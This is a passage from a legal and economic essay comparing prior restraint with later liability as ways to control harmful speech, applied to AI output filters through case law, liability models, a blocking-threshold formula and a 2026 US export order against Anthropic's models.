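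The threat of punishment can restrict speech even without a conviction. A factsheet from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) identifies vague restrictions, excessive costs and disproportionate penalties as causes of self-censorship, and cites the case of Taner Akçam, a historian of the Armenian genocide. Turkish prosecutors investigated him for "denigrating Turkishness" but never put him on trial. The European Court of Human Rights still ruled in 2011 that Turkey had violated his freedom of expression, because he lived with the risk of prosecution under a vague law.

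Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, doubts that most people reason as Schauer supposed, because they often do not know what the law says. He also cites a review of research on deterrence that found its effects "modest to negligible". He thinks people who censor themselves are mostly conforming to what they believe others expect. His criticism applies more to individuals writing online than to companies. A publisher with a legal department knows the law and employs people to make calculations much like the reporter's.

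### How liability produces filters

Most speech reaches its audience through a business the speaker doesn't own, such as a bookshop or a website. If the law makes that business liable for the speech, the business may suppress it even when the speaker is willing to risk liability. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship. The business has little incentive to protect the speech because it bears the liability but gets only a small part of the benefit.

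The classic case is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in his shop, whether or not he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction, reasoning that sellers under such a law would stock only the books they had inspected. Since nobody can read very many, the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. The Court said this censorship would be "hardly less virulent for being privately administered". Although the ordinance punished sellers only afterward, it would still have kept books off the shelves in advance.

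Officials can sometimes get this result with a letter. A Rhode Island commission told a book distributor that certain titles were objectionable and that it could recommend prosecution, and he withdrew them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court called this a system of "prior administrative restraints". Mayton pointed out that the commission had no power to ban anything. The distributor complied because of the prospect of a criminal trial, so the Court had in effect condemned later punishment while calling it prior restraint.

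An AI developer is in a similar position to the bookseller. Suppose that a typical answer earns it one cent and that a harmful answer would cost it $1 million in damages. Answering is then profitable only if the chance of harm is below one in 100 million. The risk of losing customers gives the developer a reason to block less, but even if each wrongful block cost it a dollar in lost business, it would do better to block any answer with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. No classifier is likely to sort requests that finely, so the developer would probably block whole topics, and a biology student's question about viral genes would be among the first requests refused.

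The bookseller could protect himself only by reading his books, which limited how many he could sell. A developer can run a classifier over every request without slowing its business much. Liability would have made Smith stock fewer books, but it probably won't make AI companies offer fewer answers overall, because they can filter every request and still serve everyone. A law that provides only for damages after an injury, without mentioning filters, can therefore bring about the universal advance screening that Emerson feared.

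In *Smith*, the Court required some proof that the bookseller knew what he was selling. That rule fits AI awkwardly because nobody at the developer normally reads an answer before the user does. Strictly requiring knowledge would therefore excuse the developer in almost every case. Lawmakers who want developers to take care will probably prefer a negligence rule, which makes a developer pay if its precautions were unreasonable.

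Enrique Armijo criticised a rule of this kind for social media in "Reasonableness as Censorship", another article from 2021. American law shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and some reformers would limit that protection to platforms that moderate "reasonably". Armijo argued that such a duty would lead to censorship. A platform can't be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable, and it has much more to fear from a post it left up than from one it took down, so it is safer to remove whatever looks doubtful. An AI company under the same duty would have the same reason to block doubtful answers, and it could point to an aggressive filter as proof that it had taken care.

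Liability is only one reason for filters, though. Anthropic added its extra classifier to Fable 5 after export controls, not after a lawsuit. A duty of care also doesn't have to lead to crude blocking. A court could count wrongful blocks against a developer when deciding whether a safeguard was reasonable, and a cap on damages would reduce the penalty that makes blocking attractive. If damages were $10,000 instead of $1 million, the developer in the example would tolerate a hundred times the risk.

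### A filter holds no hearing

The critics' arguments that later punishment is very restrictive, and that a narrow injunction is often better, do not show that blocking AI outputs in advance is better too. They defended injunctions because, before a judge issues one, the government names the words it objects to, the speaker answers, and a court rules on the evidence. A filter blocks a request in moments, before the user has a chance to answer.

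Mayton defined a prior restraint as a restraint on speech "without the checks and examinations of judicial review". A classifier fits that definition as well as any licensing office did, at least if the government requires it. It would also fail Redish's test, because it blocks speech before anybody has decided whether the speech is lawful. Jeffries's approach is more favorable to classifiers, because his concern was overbreadth and a very accurate classifier might block little lawful speech.

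Scordato thought an injunction was not really a prior restraint, because a determined editor could still print and accept the consequences. The user of an AI model has no such choice, because once a filter blocks an answer there is nothing to read, even if the user would risk a penalty. A government order requiring the filter would therefore be close to the literal restraint to which Scordato wanted to limit the doctrine.

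The nearest AI equivalent of *Kingsley* would be a block that a court orders after a trial. Suppose a model keeps repeating a false accusation against a named person. The person could sue, both sides could present evidence, and the judge could order the developer to block only that accusation. This would meet Rendleman's conditions for an acceptable injunction. The order would be harder to carry out than the one in *Kingsley*, where the judge had only to name the booklets. The developer would need a filter that recognised the accusation in thousands of wordings, and the filter might also block a news summary explaining that the accusation was false.

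## The case for blocking when harm cannot be undone

The main argument for advance blocking is that no court can repair some harms. A person who has been libelled can win damages and a published correction, but nobody can recall the instructions for a weapon once the wrong reader has them. In 1979 this argument persuaded an American judge to block publication of a magazine article.

### The hydrogen-bomb injunction

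*The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland said he had used only unclassified sources, and the magazine wanted to show that government secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts all data on the design of atomic weapons unless officials declassify it.

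In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He admitted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But he thought it might help a medium-sized country with its own industry and scientists to avoid dead ends. In the late 1930s, French physicists left a basic step out of their equations for a chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. A hint at the right moment could therefore save a weapons programme much time.

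In United States v. Progressive (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine article about how the hydrogen bomb works, mainly because of what he called the "disparity of risk". People can overthrow a dictator, a legislature can repeal a bad law, and a higher court can correct a judge, but nobody can correct a mistake that has killed people. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also thought the public would lose little, because people could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. The Pentagon Papers case was different because those documents were historical and the government had no specific statute against disclosing them.

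Warren never estimated how likely the article was to lead to annihilation. When the possible harm is the end of the world, almost any chance of it outweighs the value of publishing a magazine article, and the same reasoning might justify blocking a good physics textbook.

Other people then published the secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator pointing out where the information was already in print. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers published it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, included the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper printed Hansen's letter, and several more threatened to. The government then gave up the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United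 States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and Morland's article appeared in November.

The injunction bound only one magazine, so anyone else with the same knowledge could still disclose it in a letter. A block on one AI model has the same weakness if a textbook or a rival model gives the same answer.

The Federation of American Scientists, which urged both sides to settle, told Warren that similar conflicts could arise over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different sources. The group said such research might reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish and also raise questions that the public badly needed to discuss. AI developers now face the same problem with their biology filters.

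### When the threat of paying does not deter

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983, published 1984) gave a more general account of when it is better to act in advance. He compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Safety regulation sets the precautions people must take before an accident happens. Liability makes them pay for the harm afterwards, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to be careful.

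Shavell's choice between regulation in advance and liability afterward depends on four things: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party who causes harm could pay for all of it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He was writing about accidents. AI misuse is more complicated because two parties contribute to the harm, the attacker who intends it and the developer whose model helps.

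The difference in knowledge between developers and regulators mostly favours liability. A developer can test its own model and study the requests it receives, so it usually knows better than a regulator what a given filter would catch and what it would block by mistake. If the developer has to pay for harm, it can use that knowledge to choose its own precautions. Governments may know more about weapons, though, since they have classified intelligence about what terrorists are trying to make. The attacker knows the most about the purpose of a request, but he won't use that knowledge to prevent harm he wants to cause.

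The case for blocking in advance is stronger when the harm could exceed what the person responsible can pay. Someone with $50,000 can lose only $50,000 in court, whether he causes a million dollars of damage or a billion. Lawyers call such a person "judgment-proof". A big AI company could pay far more, but no company could pay for a pandemic. Money is also a poor remedy for death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence liability alone is inefficient when victims can get only partial compensation, as after a death or a serious injury, and that the best policy may then add regulation.

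An attacker may also avoid being sued by staying anonymous or living abroad. The developer is easier to find, but victims would need to obtain the conversation and prove that the AI's answer made a difference. If they could do that for only one harm in five, the developer would expect to pay a fifth of the damage it helped to cause. A court could in principle restore the developer's incentive to prevent harm by awarding five times the damage in the cases that victims win, but this works only if the developer can afford the larger sum, which it couldn't after a catastrophe.

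Liability costs less to administer than regulation when harms are rare, because courts spend nothing on activities that hurt nobody, while a regulator has to write rules and inspect companies even in years without an accident. Automation weakens this advantage, since a classifier can check each request cheaply. But the lawful work a filter stops is a larger loss than the expense of running it, and that loss never appears in an administrative budget.

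Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, and that governments should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. AI harms divide in much the same way. If a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund and the shop refuses to pay, the customer knows whom to sue and the shop can pay the judgment. Someone who spreads a pathogen with an AI model's help may be impossible to find and could never pay for the damage. Even then, the knowledge factor is a reason for a government to leave much of the filter's design to the developer.

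### Using a safety rule and liability together

Regulation and liability can also make up for each other's defects. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that regulators know too little about each firm and that some firms escape suit or cannot pay damages. A single rule is too strict for firms whose accidents would be small and too lenient for firms whose accidents would be large. If firms also face liability, the rule can be a minimum for everyone, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous firms to take more precautions.

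In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 1990), Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen found a reason to combine liability with safety regulation even for firms that can pay damages and are always sued for the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, a court sets the standard of care only after the accident, so a firm has to choose its precautions without knowing the standard.

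Suppose a developer can buy a basic filter for $1 million a year, which leaves expected harm of $10 million, or a better one for $4 million, which leaves expected harm of $5 million. Society should want the better filter, because it reduces the total of filter price and expected harm from $11 million to $9 million. A developer that knows courts require the better filter will buy it, because it then pays $4 million and owes no damages, whereas with the basic filter it would expect to pay $11 million.

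Now suppose the law is so unsettled that the developer sees a 50% chance of losing in court with either filter. The basic filter will cost it $1 million plus half of $10 million, or $6 million. The better one will cost $4 million plus half of $5 million, or $6.5 million. The developer buys the basic filter, and the public is less safe than it should be.

A little uncertainty has the opposite effect. A firm that knows roughly where the standard lies has a reason to take slightly more care than it requires, because a small extra precaution greatly reduces the firm's chance of falling short. Kolstad and colleagues gave car accidents as an example of an area where the standard is settled, and genetic engineering, a new technology in 1987, as one where it was not. The standard for AI misuse is much closer to the one for genetic engineering at that time.

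A minimum safety rule corrects the shortfall by ruling out the cheapest option. But if firms also face liability, regulators should set the minimum below the ideal level of care. A firm will usually exceed the minimum because a court might still demand more, so a minimum set at the ideal level pushes the firm past it. The rule should match the ideal only if victims have no chance of winning a lawsuit, as might happen with a harm so new that nobody understands its consequences, though many suspect they would be catastrophic. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) fills a small gap in the original argument by adding one mild premise.

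An AI developer that takes too much care blocks harmless requests. It counts the customers it loses but not the full loss to a student or researcher, so it may become too cautious sooner than the model predicts. A legislature that makes developers liable for harm should therefore require less filtering than it would if filtering were the only protection. This assumes, as the model does, that regulators set and enforce the minimum level of filtering without error.

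### The button that prevents assaults

These economic models assume that everyone can recognise harm. But disputes about speech are often about whether it is harmful at all. In *Content Moderation Online*, the law professors Chiao and Harel (2023) examined the choice between prevention and punishment with these disputes in mind.

In one thought experiment, A is about to assault B, and you can press a button that makes A lose interest. Pressing it causes A no pain, spares B the assault and keeps A out of prison, so there seems to be no reason not to press it. But many people would hesitate to press a button that infallibly prevented *all* assaults. One reason is that Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent, which, taken literally, includes a comforting hug or a pat on the back. The button would prevent even the harmless touching that a prosecutor could ignore.

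Chiao and Harel name four factors that should affect the decision to press. The first is fit, which is how closely the acts a rule covers match the acts it is meant to stop. Hate speech rules fit badly, because people can recognise examples without being able to say what they have in common. Sometimes nobody can apply a rule until after the event. Whether an insult provokes a fight, for example, depends on who hears it and where. But a more detailed rule is worth writing if people will use it often enough, as on YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute.

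Error cost is the harm done by each kind of mistake. Missing a series of posts that urge someone to commit suicide could lead to a death, while blocking some innocent posts might do little harm. With political "misinformation", wrongful blocks may be worse, because governments can use the label against their opponents. Chiao and Harel suggest imagining that people with very different views from your own have taken over the censor's office. Volume also matters, because thousands of abusive messages may do more harm than a few wrongful bans, even if one wrongful ban is worse than one abusive message.

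The third factor is transparency. Outsiders can scrutinize a punishment more easily than a platform's internal rules, which are hard to observe, because a punishment concerns a particular act that people can argue about. Specialists had long discussed unjustified police violence, but public opinion changed only after a video showed a killing. A trial for directing hatred at another person can also remind the public why the rule against it exists. Transparency matters less when the facts are easy to establish and there is little to debate.

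The last factor, normative adaptation, is the ability of rules to change as circumstances and values do. Rosa Parks broke a bus's segregation rules, and the argument that followed helped to end them. A perfect button would have prevented her from breaking them. Chiao and Harel conclude that breaking a rule can sometimes benefit society even if the person had no right to break it. When a rule operates in advance, only the people in charge of it can easily change it. That can be useful if they are experts who keep up with new evidence, but dangerous if they follow fashion or never revisit their decisions.

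The authors assign no weights to the factors. They conclude that prevention is generally most suitable for "tightly specified, high-stakes expressive acts, subject to stable and widely agreed upon norms".

Known child sexual abuse images meet every part of that description. Analysts have already examined each image and added its digital fingerprint to a list, so software only has to check whether a new file matches. Each time somebody shares an image, the child in it suffers a further wrong that no punishment can undo. It is also hard to imagine society ever accepting these images.

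The case for blocking is weaker when a person or a classifier has to decide what an unfamiliar picture shows. Facebook once censored the famous photograph of Kim Phuc, a girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, and Chiao and Harel imagine a grandparent unable to share a picture of a newborn. A list of confirmed images would block neither picture. An AI developer can use such a list to catch known images that users upload, but not images that a model has just generated, because their fingerprints aren't on any list. The developer needs a classifier for those, and it will wrongly block some legitimate pictures, as Facebook did.

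Questions about dangerous viruses are harder to judge. The stakes are at least as high, and almost everyone agrees that nobody should release a pathogen, but blocking these questions would also hinder vaccine research, which involves many of the same ones. When the factors conflict, it helps to put numbers on them.

### The blocking threshold

The calculation needs five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that a request is harmful
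- *H* is the harm that follows if it is harmful and the developer answers it
- *r* is the share of that harm that later remedies prevent or repair
- *L* is the loss to a harmless user from a wrongful block
- *a* is the share of that loss that the user recovers through an appeal or a fallback model

If the developer answers, the expected loss is *q*(1−*r*)*H*, the chance of harm multiplied by the harm that remains after later remedies have done what they can. If it blocks, the expected loss is (1−*q*)(1−*a*)*L*, the chance that the user was harmless multiplied by what that user permanently loses. Blocking is better when

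*q*(1−*r*)*H* > (1−*q*)(1−*a*)*L*.

Solving for *q* gives the blocking threshold, the probability of harm above which the developer should block:

*q* > (1−*a*)*L* / [(1−*a*)*L* + (1−*r*)*H*].

The table sets *L* to 1, so *H* is a multiple of the loss from one wrongful block. It sets *a* to 0, which means a blocked user recovers nothing.

| Harm (*H*) | Share remedied later (*r*) | Harm left over | Blocking threshold (*q*) |
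|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 8,000 | about 0.000125, or 1 in 8,001 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 500 | about 0.002, or 1 in 501 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 20 | about 0.048, or 1 in 21 |

When later remedies repair only a fifth of a very large harm, the developer should block even a request that is 99.98% likely to be innocent. If the remedies repaired 95% of the same harm, the probability of harm needed to justify blocking would be sixteen times higher. The size of a harm alone therefore does not justify blocking. A large financial fraud that a bank can reverse the next day may call for a looser filter than a smaller but permanent injury.

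The filter in the earlier example, which stopped about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, looked indefensible by the standards of American overbreadth law. A request it stops has roughly a 1% chance of being harmful. That is above the threshold in both cases where *H* is 10,000, so the filter is worth having there despite its mistakes. It is well below the 1 in 21 threshold for the smaller harm, so a developer should not use the filter in that case.

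Sending blocked requests to a less capable model can justify diverting more of them, which users may not like. If this fallback recovers 90% of the value a blocked user would have lost, the strictest threshold in the table falls from a 1 in 8,001 chance that a request is harmful to 1 in 80,001. In the same example, 100 requests in every million were harmful, or 1 in 10,000. The average request would then be above the threshold, so a developer that cannot tell requests apart should send all of them to the fallback. This arithmetic makes it easier to justify Claude Fable 5's early biology filter, which diverted almost every biology question, provided that the fallback recovered most of the value.

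*H* should include only the harm that this answer adds. If an attacker could get nine-tenths of the same help from a library, *H* falls from 10,000 to 1,000 and, with *r* still at 0.2, the threshold rises to 1 in 801. Warren considered this point in the *Progressive* case when he asked how much of the article was already public. He decided that some essential concepts were not, but the newspapers later made the question moot.

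The other quantities are also hard to measure. A developer rarely learns what a user did with an answer, so it would struggle to show that a group of requests carries a risk of 1 in 4,000 rather than 1 in 16,000, and the strictest threshold lies between those figures. *r* depends on how quickly somebody notices the harm and whether anything can still stop it. *L* is also an average, and blocking a question from a vaccine laboratory may do far more harm than blocking one from a curious teenager.

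### Communists and the discounted evil

American judges have used a similar calculation, and its history is not encouraging. Eugene Dennis and other leaders of the US Communist Party were convicted of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, and nearly all received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Courts then generally required a "clear and present danger" before the government could punish speech. But prosecutors had produced no evidence that a revolution was close, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)*.

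Judge Learned Hand, who heard the first appeal, restated the test as whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, this relieved the government of having to show that violence was imminent. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's wording in an opinion for four justices.

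Hand's gravity discounted by improbability is *q* multiplied by *H*, and the restriction on speech corresponds to the loss from blocking. He had no separate term for *r*, but a judge can still consider whether a later or milder measure would do, because the restriction must be necessary. *Dennis* was about punishment rather than prior restraint, but the defendants went to prison for advocacy before any uprising, so the government acted well before the harm it feared.

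One objection is that officials inflate *H*, as Vinson did in his opinion. He called the government's survival "the ultimate value of any society", then refused to make the plot's chance of success the criterion, because even an uprising "doomed from the outset" would do physical and political damage. That may be true, but the relevant harm is then the damage from a failed uprising, which is much smaller than the loss of the government. Vinson in effect used the gravity of a successful revolution without discounting it for the likelihood of failure.

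In a dissent reproduced by the University of Pennsylvania, Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the danger was slight because Americans knew what Soviet communism was and "want none of it". In the commentary *Dennis v. United States*, Fornieri credits Douglas and his fellow dissenter Hugo Black with warning that frightened people readily trade liberty for temporary safety.

Overestimating the harm greatly lowers the threshold for blocking. If the true harm is 100 and later remedies repair a fifth of it, the developer should block at a risk of about 1 in 81. An official who puts the harm at 10,000 will want to block at 1 in 8,001, and will stop many harmless requests whose risk lies between the two. If he thinks civilisation is at stake, he can justify blocking almost anything. A developer in a hurry to sell a new model is tempted instead to set *H* too low.

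One protection is to forbid officials, in most cases, from weighing the probability of harm against its severity. Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case, under which disclosure must "surely" cause irreparable damage, requires near certainty however severe the harm would be. This prevents officials from using a remote risk of catastrophe to justify censorship. But a weapons filter that followed the test would let through nearly every dangerous request, since a developer can almost never be sure what a stranger intends.

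Another protection is to let someone challenge the estimate of harm. Warren read statements from experts on both sides before he ruled, and found that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" completely disagreed about the danger. He may have given the government's fears too much weight, but the magazine had a chance to argue that they were exaggerated. When a filter blocks a biology question, the user usually cannot even find out what estimate the developer used.

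## The case for advance review with procedural safeguards

Judge Warren stopped the hydrogen-bomb article only after the magazine had argued its case in court. Some judges and lawyers think a hearing like that can make advance review of speech acceptable, as long as the government must quickly justify each refusal to a court. The leading American authority is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case.

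### What a censor has to prove

Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a state board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state prosecuted him solely for that, even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction. It objected to Maryland's procedure but, as in 1961, did not forbid film licensing altogether. If the board refused a film, the exhibitor had to start a court case and persuade a judge that the film deserved protection. Nobody could show the film in the meantime, and the law set no deadline for a ruling. In the one reported appeal that gave dates, the exhibitor waited four months for a first decision and six for a final ruling in the film's favor. Few exhibitors would fight that long over one film when they could show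 another, so the board's decision was usually final.

Justice William Brennan's opinion shifted most of this work to the censor:

- Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- In court, the censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Any restraint before the ruling may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
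- The procedure must lead to a prompt final decision by a judge.

Like Emerson, Brennan thought that "the censor's business is to censor", so he trusted an independent court more than a censor. He cited the New York law from *Kingsley*, which gave booksellers quick trials, as a possible model.

The Court clarified what counted as "short" in later cases. In 1968 it rejected a Chicago film ordinance because 50 to 57 days could pass before the city had to go to court. In 1971 it let customs officers seize obscene imports, but only by reading into the statute a requirement that a court case start within 14 days and end within 60 more.

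The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under Maryland's law, a film that nobody could prove either obscene or harmless stayed off the screen, but under *Freedman* the public gets to see it. The censor must also pay for a lawsuit each time it wants to ban a film, which gives it a reason to let doubtful films pass.

Justices William O. Douglas and Hugo Black agreed that Freedman should win but would have abolished film censorship entirely. The *Freedman* rules reduce the number and length of wrongful refusals, but even a scrupulous board makes every filmmaker ask permission. Llansó made the same objection to upload filters.

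### Official discretion and park permits

A quick hearing does little good if the judge has no standard to apply. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance in Lakewood, Ohio, that let the mayor refuse permits for newspaper vending boxes, or attach any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". A mayor with that much freedom could punish a hostile newspaper and give an innocent explanation, and a newspaper might soften its coverage to keep its boxes.

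Two years later, in *FW/PBS v. Dallas*, the Court considered a licence for sexually oriented businesses. City inspectors had to approve the premises first, but the ordinance set no deadline, so they could in effect refuse a licence by delaying indefinitely. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the US might restrict dangerous AI, quotes the Court's warning about "unbridled discretion in the hands of a government official or agency".

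But three justices in the Dallas case thought the city did not have to start the court case itself. They reasoned that a business that needs a licence to open at all has more reason to sue than a cinema with one film at stake. An AI developer waiting to release a model is more like the business, so a court might not make the government sue first.

The rules are looser still when officials do not consider what anyone intends to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana challenged a rule requiring a permit for park events of more than fifty people. The Court held unanimously that the *Freedman* safeguards did not apply, because the rule controlled the use of the park and covered picnics as well as rallies. But the Court still required standards clear enough for a judge to review a refusal. Chicago's rule listed thirteen grounds for refusal and required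 officials to decide within 28 days and explain their reasons. Mark and Scher therefore go slightly too far when they read the case to mean that content-neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards.

### Other legal systems

Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights (1969), a treaty among countries in the Americas, largely rules out advance review, even with procedural safeguards. Under the article, expression "shall not be subject to prior censorship", but states may impose liability afterwards through laws necessary to protect interests such as reputation or national security. The one exception lets states control access to public entertainments to protect children. Chile used film licensing to ban *The Last Temptation of Christ*, and in 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated the treaty, even though Chile's supreme court had reviewed the ban.

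Read literally, Article 13 would bar a member state from ordering an AI company to block weapon instructions before an adult received them, even after a fair hearing. The state could only punish someone later, which is a poor remedy for the harms in Warren's case. The treaty does not bind the United States, which signed it but never ratified it.

The European Court of Human Rights allows prior restraints but reviews them closely. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), British courts had barred two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The Court said the dangers of prior restraint call for "the most careful scrutiny" and described news as a "perishable commodity". It narrowly accepted the injunctions for their first year. But after an American publisher released the book in July 1987, British readers could get it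 and the information was no longer secret, so the Court unanimously found that the injunctions had violated the newspapers' rights from then on. A lawful restraint can therefore become unlawful as the facts change, so somebody has to keep checking whether it still serves its purpose.

In *Yildirim v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block one website that insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The telecommunications authority said this was technically possible only by blocking all of Google Sites, the service that hosted the page. Ahmet Yildirim, who kept his academic work on another site there, lost access to it. The European Court ruled for him because the Turkish judges had not asked whether a narrower measure would work or weighed the effect on everyone else. It required tight legal control over the scope of a block and effective judicial review.

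An EU copyright directive makes large platforms use their best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that this forced platforms to check uploads automatically before publication. The Court agreed that it did, at least for the biggest platforms, and that the duty restricted free expression. But it upheld the directive because the law also forbids platforms from blocking lawful uploads. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with EU law.

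This limits what platforms may leave to a filter. Software can match an uploaded film against the original, but it cannot easily identify a parody, and the Court said platforms do not have to block content if they would need to assess its legality independently. Copyright owners must supply the information that identifies a work and give reasons for a request to block it. Users have a right to a quick complaint procedure with human review, and can then go to court. The Court accepted the screening of all uploads, but only for a relatively well-defined wrong and with people to correct the filter's mistakes. Unlike copied films, few dangerous AI requests have an original to compare them with.

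### The British Online Safety Bill

Open Rights Group's *Legal Advice on Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill* (2023) applied the European cases to a proposed British law. The bill required online platforms to take proportionate measures to prevent users from "encountering" certain illegal content, including terrorist propaganda and fraud. The group's lawyers called this duty a prior restraint because they could not see how a platform would meet it without screening posts at upload.

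The lawyers thought software would struggle with the legal questions. Fraud, for example, requires dishonesty, which a classifier cannot establish by reading a post. The government had said that platforms might have to remove images of migrants crossing the Channel if a post showed the crossings "in a positive light", and the lawyers wondered what a filter would do with a photograph with no caption. Under the bill, a platform needed only "reasonable grounds to infer" that content was illegal.

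Under the bill, a platform that let illegal content through risked a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever was greater, but one that blocked a lawful post risked almost nothing. It did not have to tell most users that it had blocked their posts, or why. Users could complain, but the bill set no deadline for an answer and gave them no compensation or appeal to a court. They also could not sue the company under the Human Rights Act, because that act binds only public authorities.

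The lawyers' conclusion depended on their prediction that platforms would screen everything. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023 with the duty largely intact, and platforms have had to comply with it since March 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, issues codes that define what compliance means. The first codes recommended automated detection mainly for known child sexual abuse images and links to them, which is much narrower than the lawyers feared. The act also requires an accessible complaints procedure, and Ofcom asks platforms in its codes to restore content after a successful appeal. But the act sets no general deadline for deciding a complaint, so a post about today's news can still lose its value while the user waits.

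### The order of 12 June 2026

The US Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was formally a licensing requirement. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model.

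The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors to particular Chinese buyers. It had never before sent one covering foreigners everywhere.

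Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an export will help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the reported cyber capabilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that regulation against every foreign person.

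It is also doubtful that a foreigner who asks a model a question has received an export. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on an American model's answers and so extract its abilities. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce had none.

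The law is unsettled on whether access to a model counts as speech, so the *Freedman* rules may not have bound Commerce. They are still a useful standard for judging what it did.

Commerce did not go to court or prove anything before the order took effect. Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials described the evidence only verbally. The company had to work out which report had alarmed the officials. It could have applied for a licence, but like the Maryland exhibitor, it would have been asking the same officials to change their minds.

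The order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Customs officers in the 1971 case had 14 days to start a court case over a packet of photographs, so Commerce missed even that deadline. The order also did more than preserve the status quo, since the public had already been using Fable 5 for three days. On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but kept the licence requirement on Fable 5.

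The order was hard to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger mostly has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. It said in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences". Commerce lifted the controls itself a week after Legion sued.

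A faster lawsuit might not have helped, because American courts have been reluctant to suspend export licensing even where the procedure looks bad. But the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won in 1996, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that licensing of his encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint.

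Later challengers were less successful. The company Defense Distributed wanted to publish computer files for making guns, and EFF (2015) supported it with a brief arguing that a speech licence without procedural safeguards is invalid. The appeal court left that question undecided. According to the case summary site Midpage, it refused an injunction because the files would spread worldwide and nobody could recall them. In another case, Stagg, P.C. (2017) told the Supreme Court that arms-export licensing let officials refuse for any reason, set no meaningful deadline and barred judicial review. The trial judge had assumed that the restraint was unconstitutional and had found that it did irreparable harm, but still refused to suspend it. Courts can therefore deny relief because of Warren's "disparity of risk" without ruling on the procedural argument.

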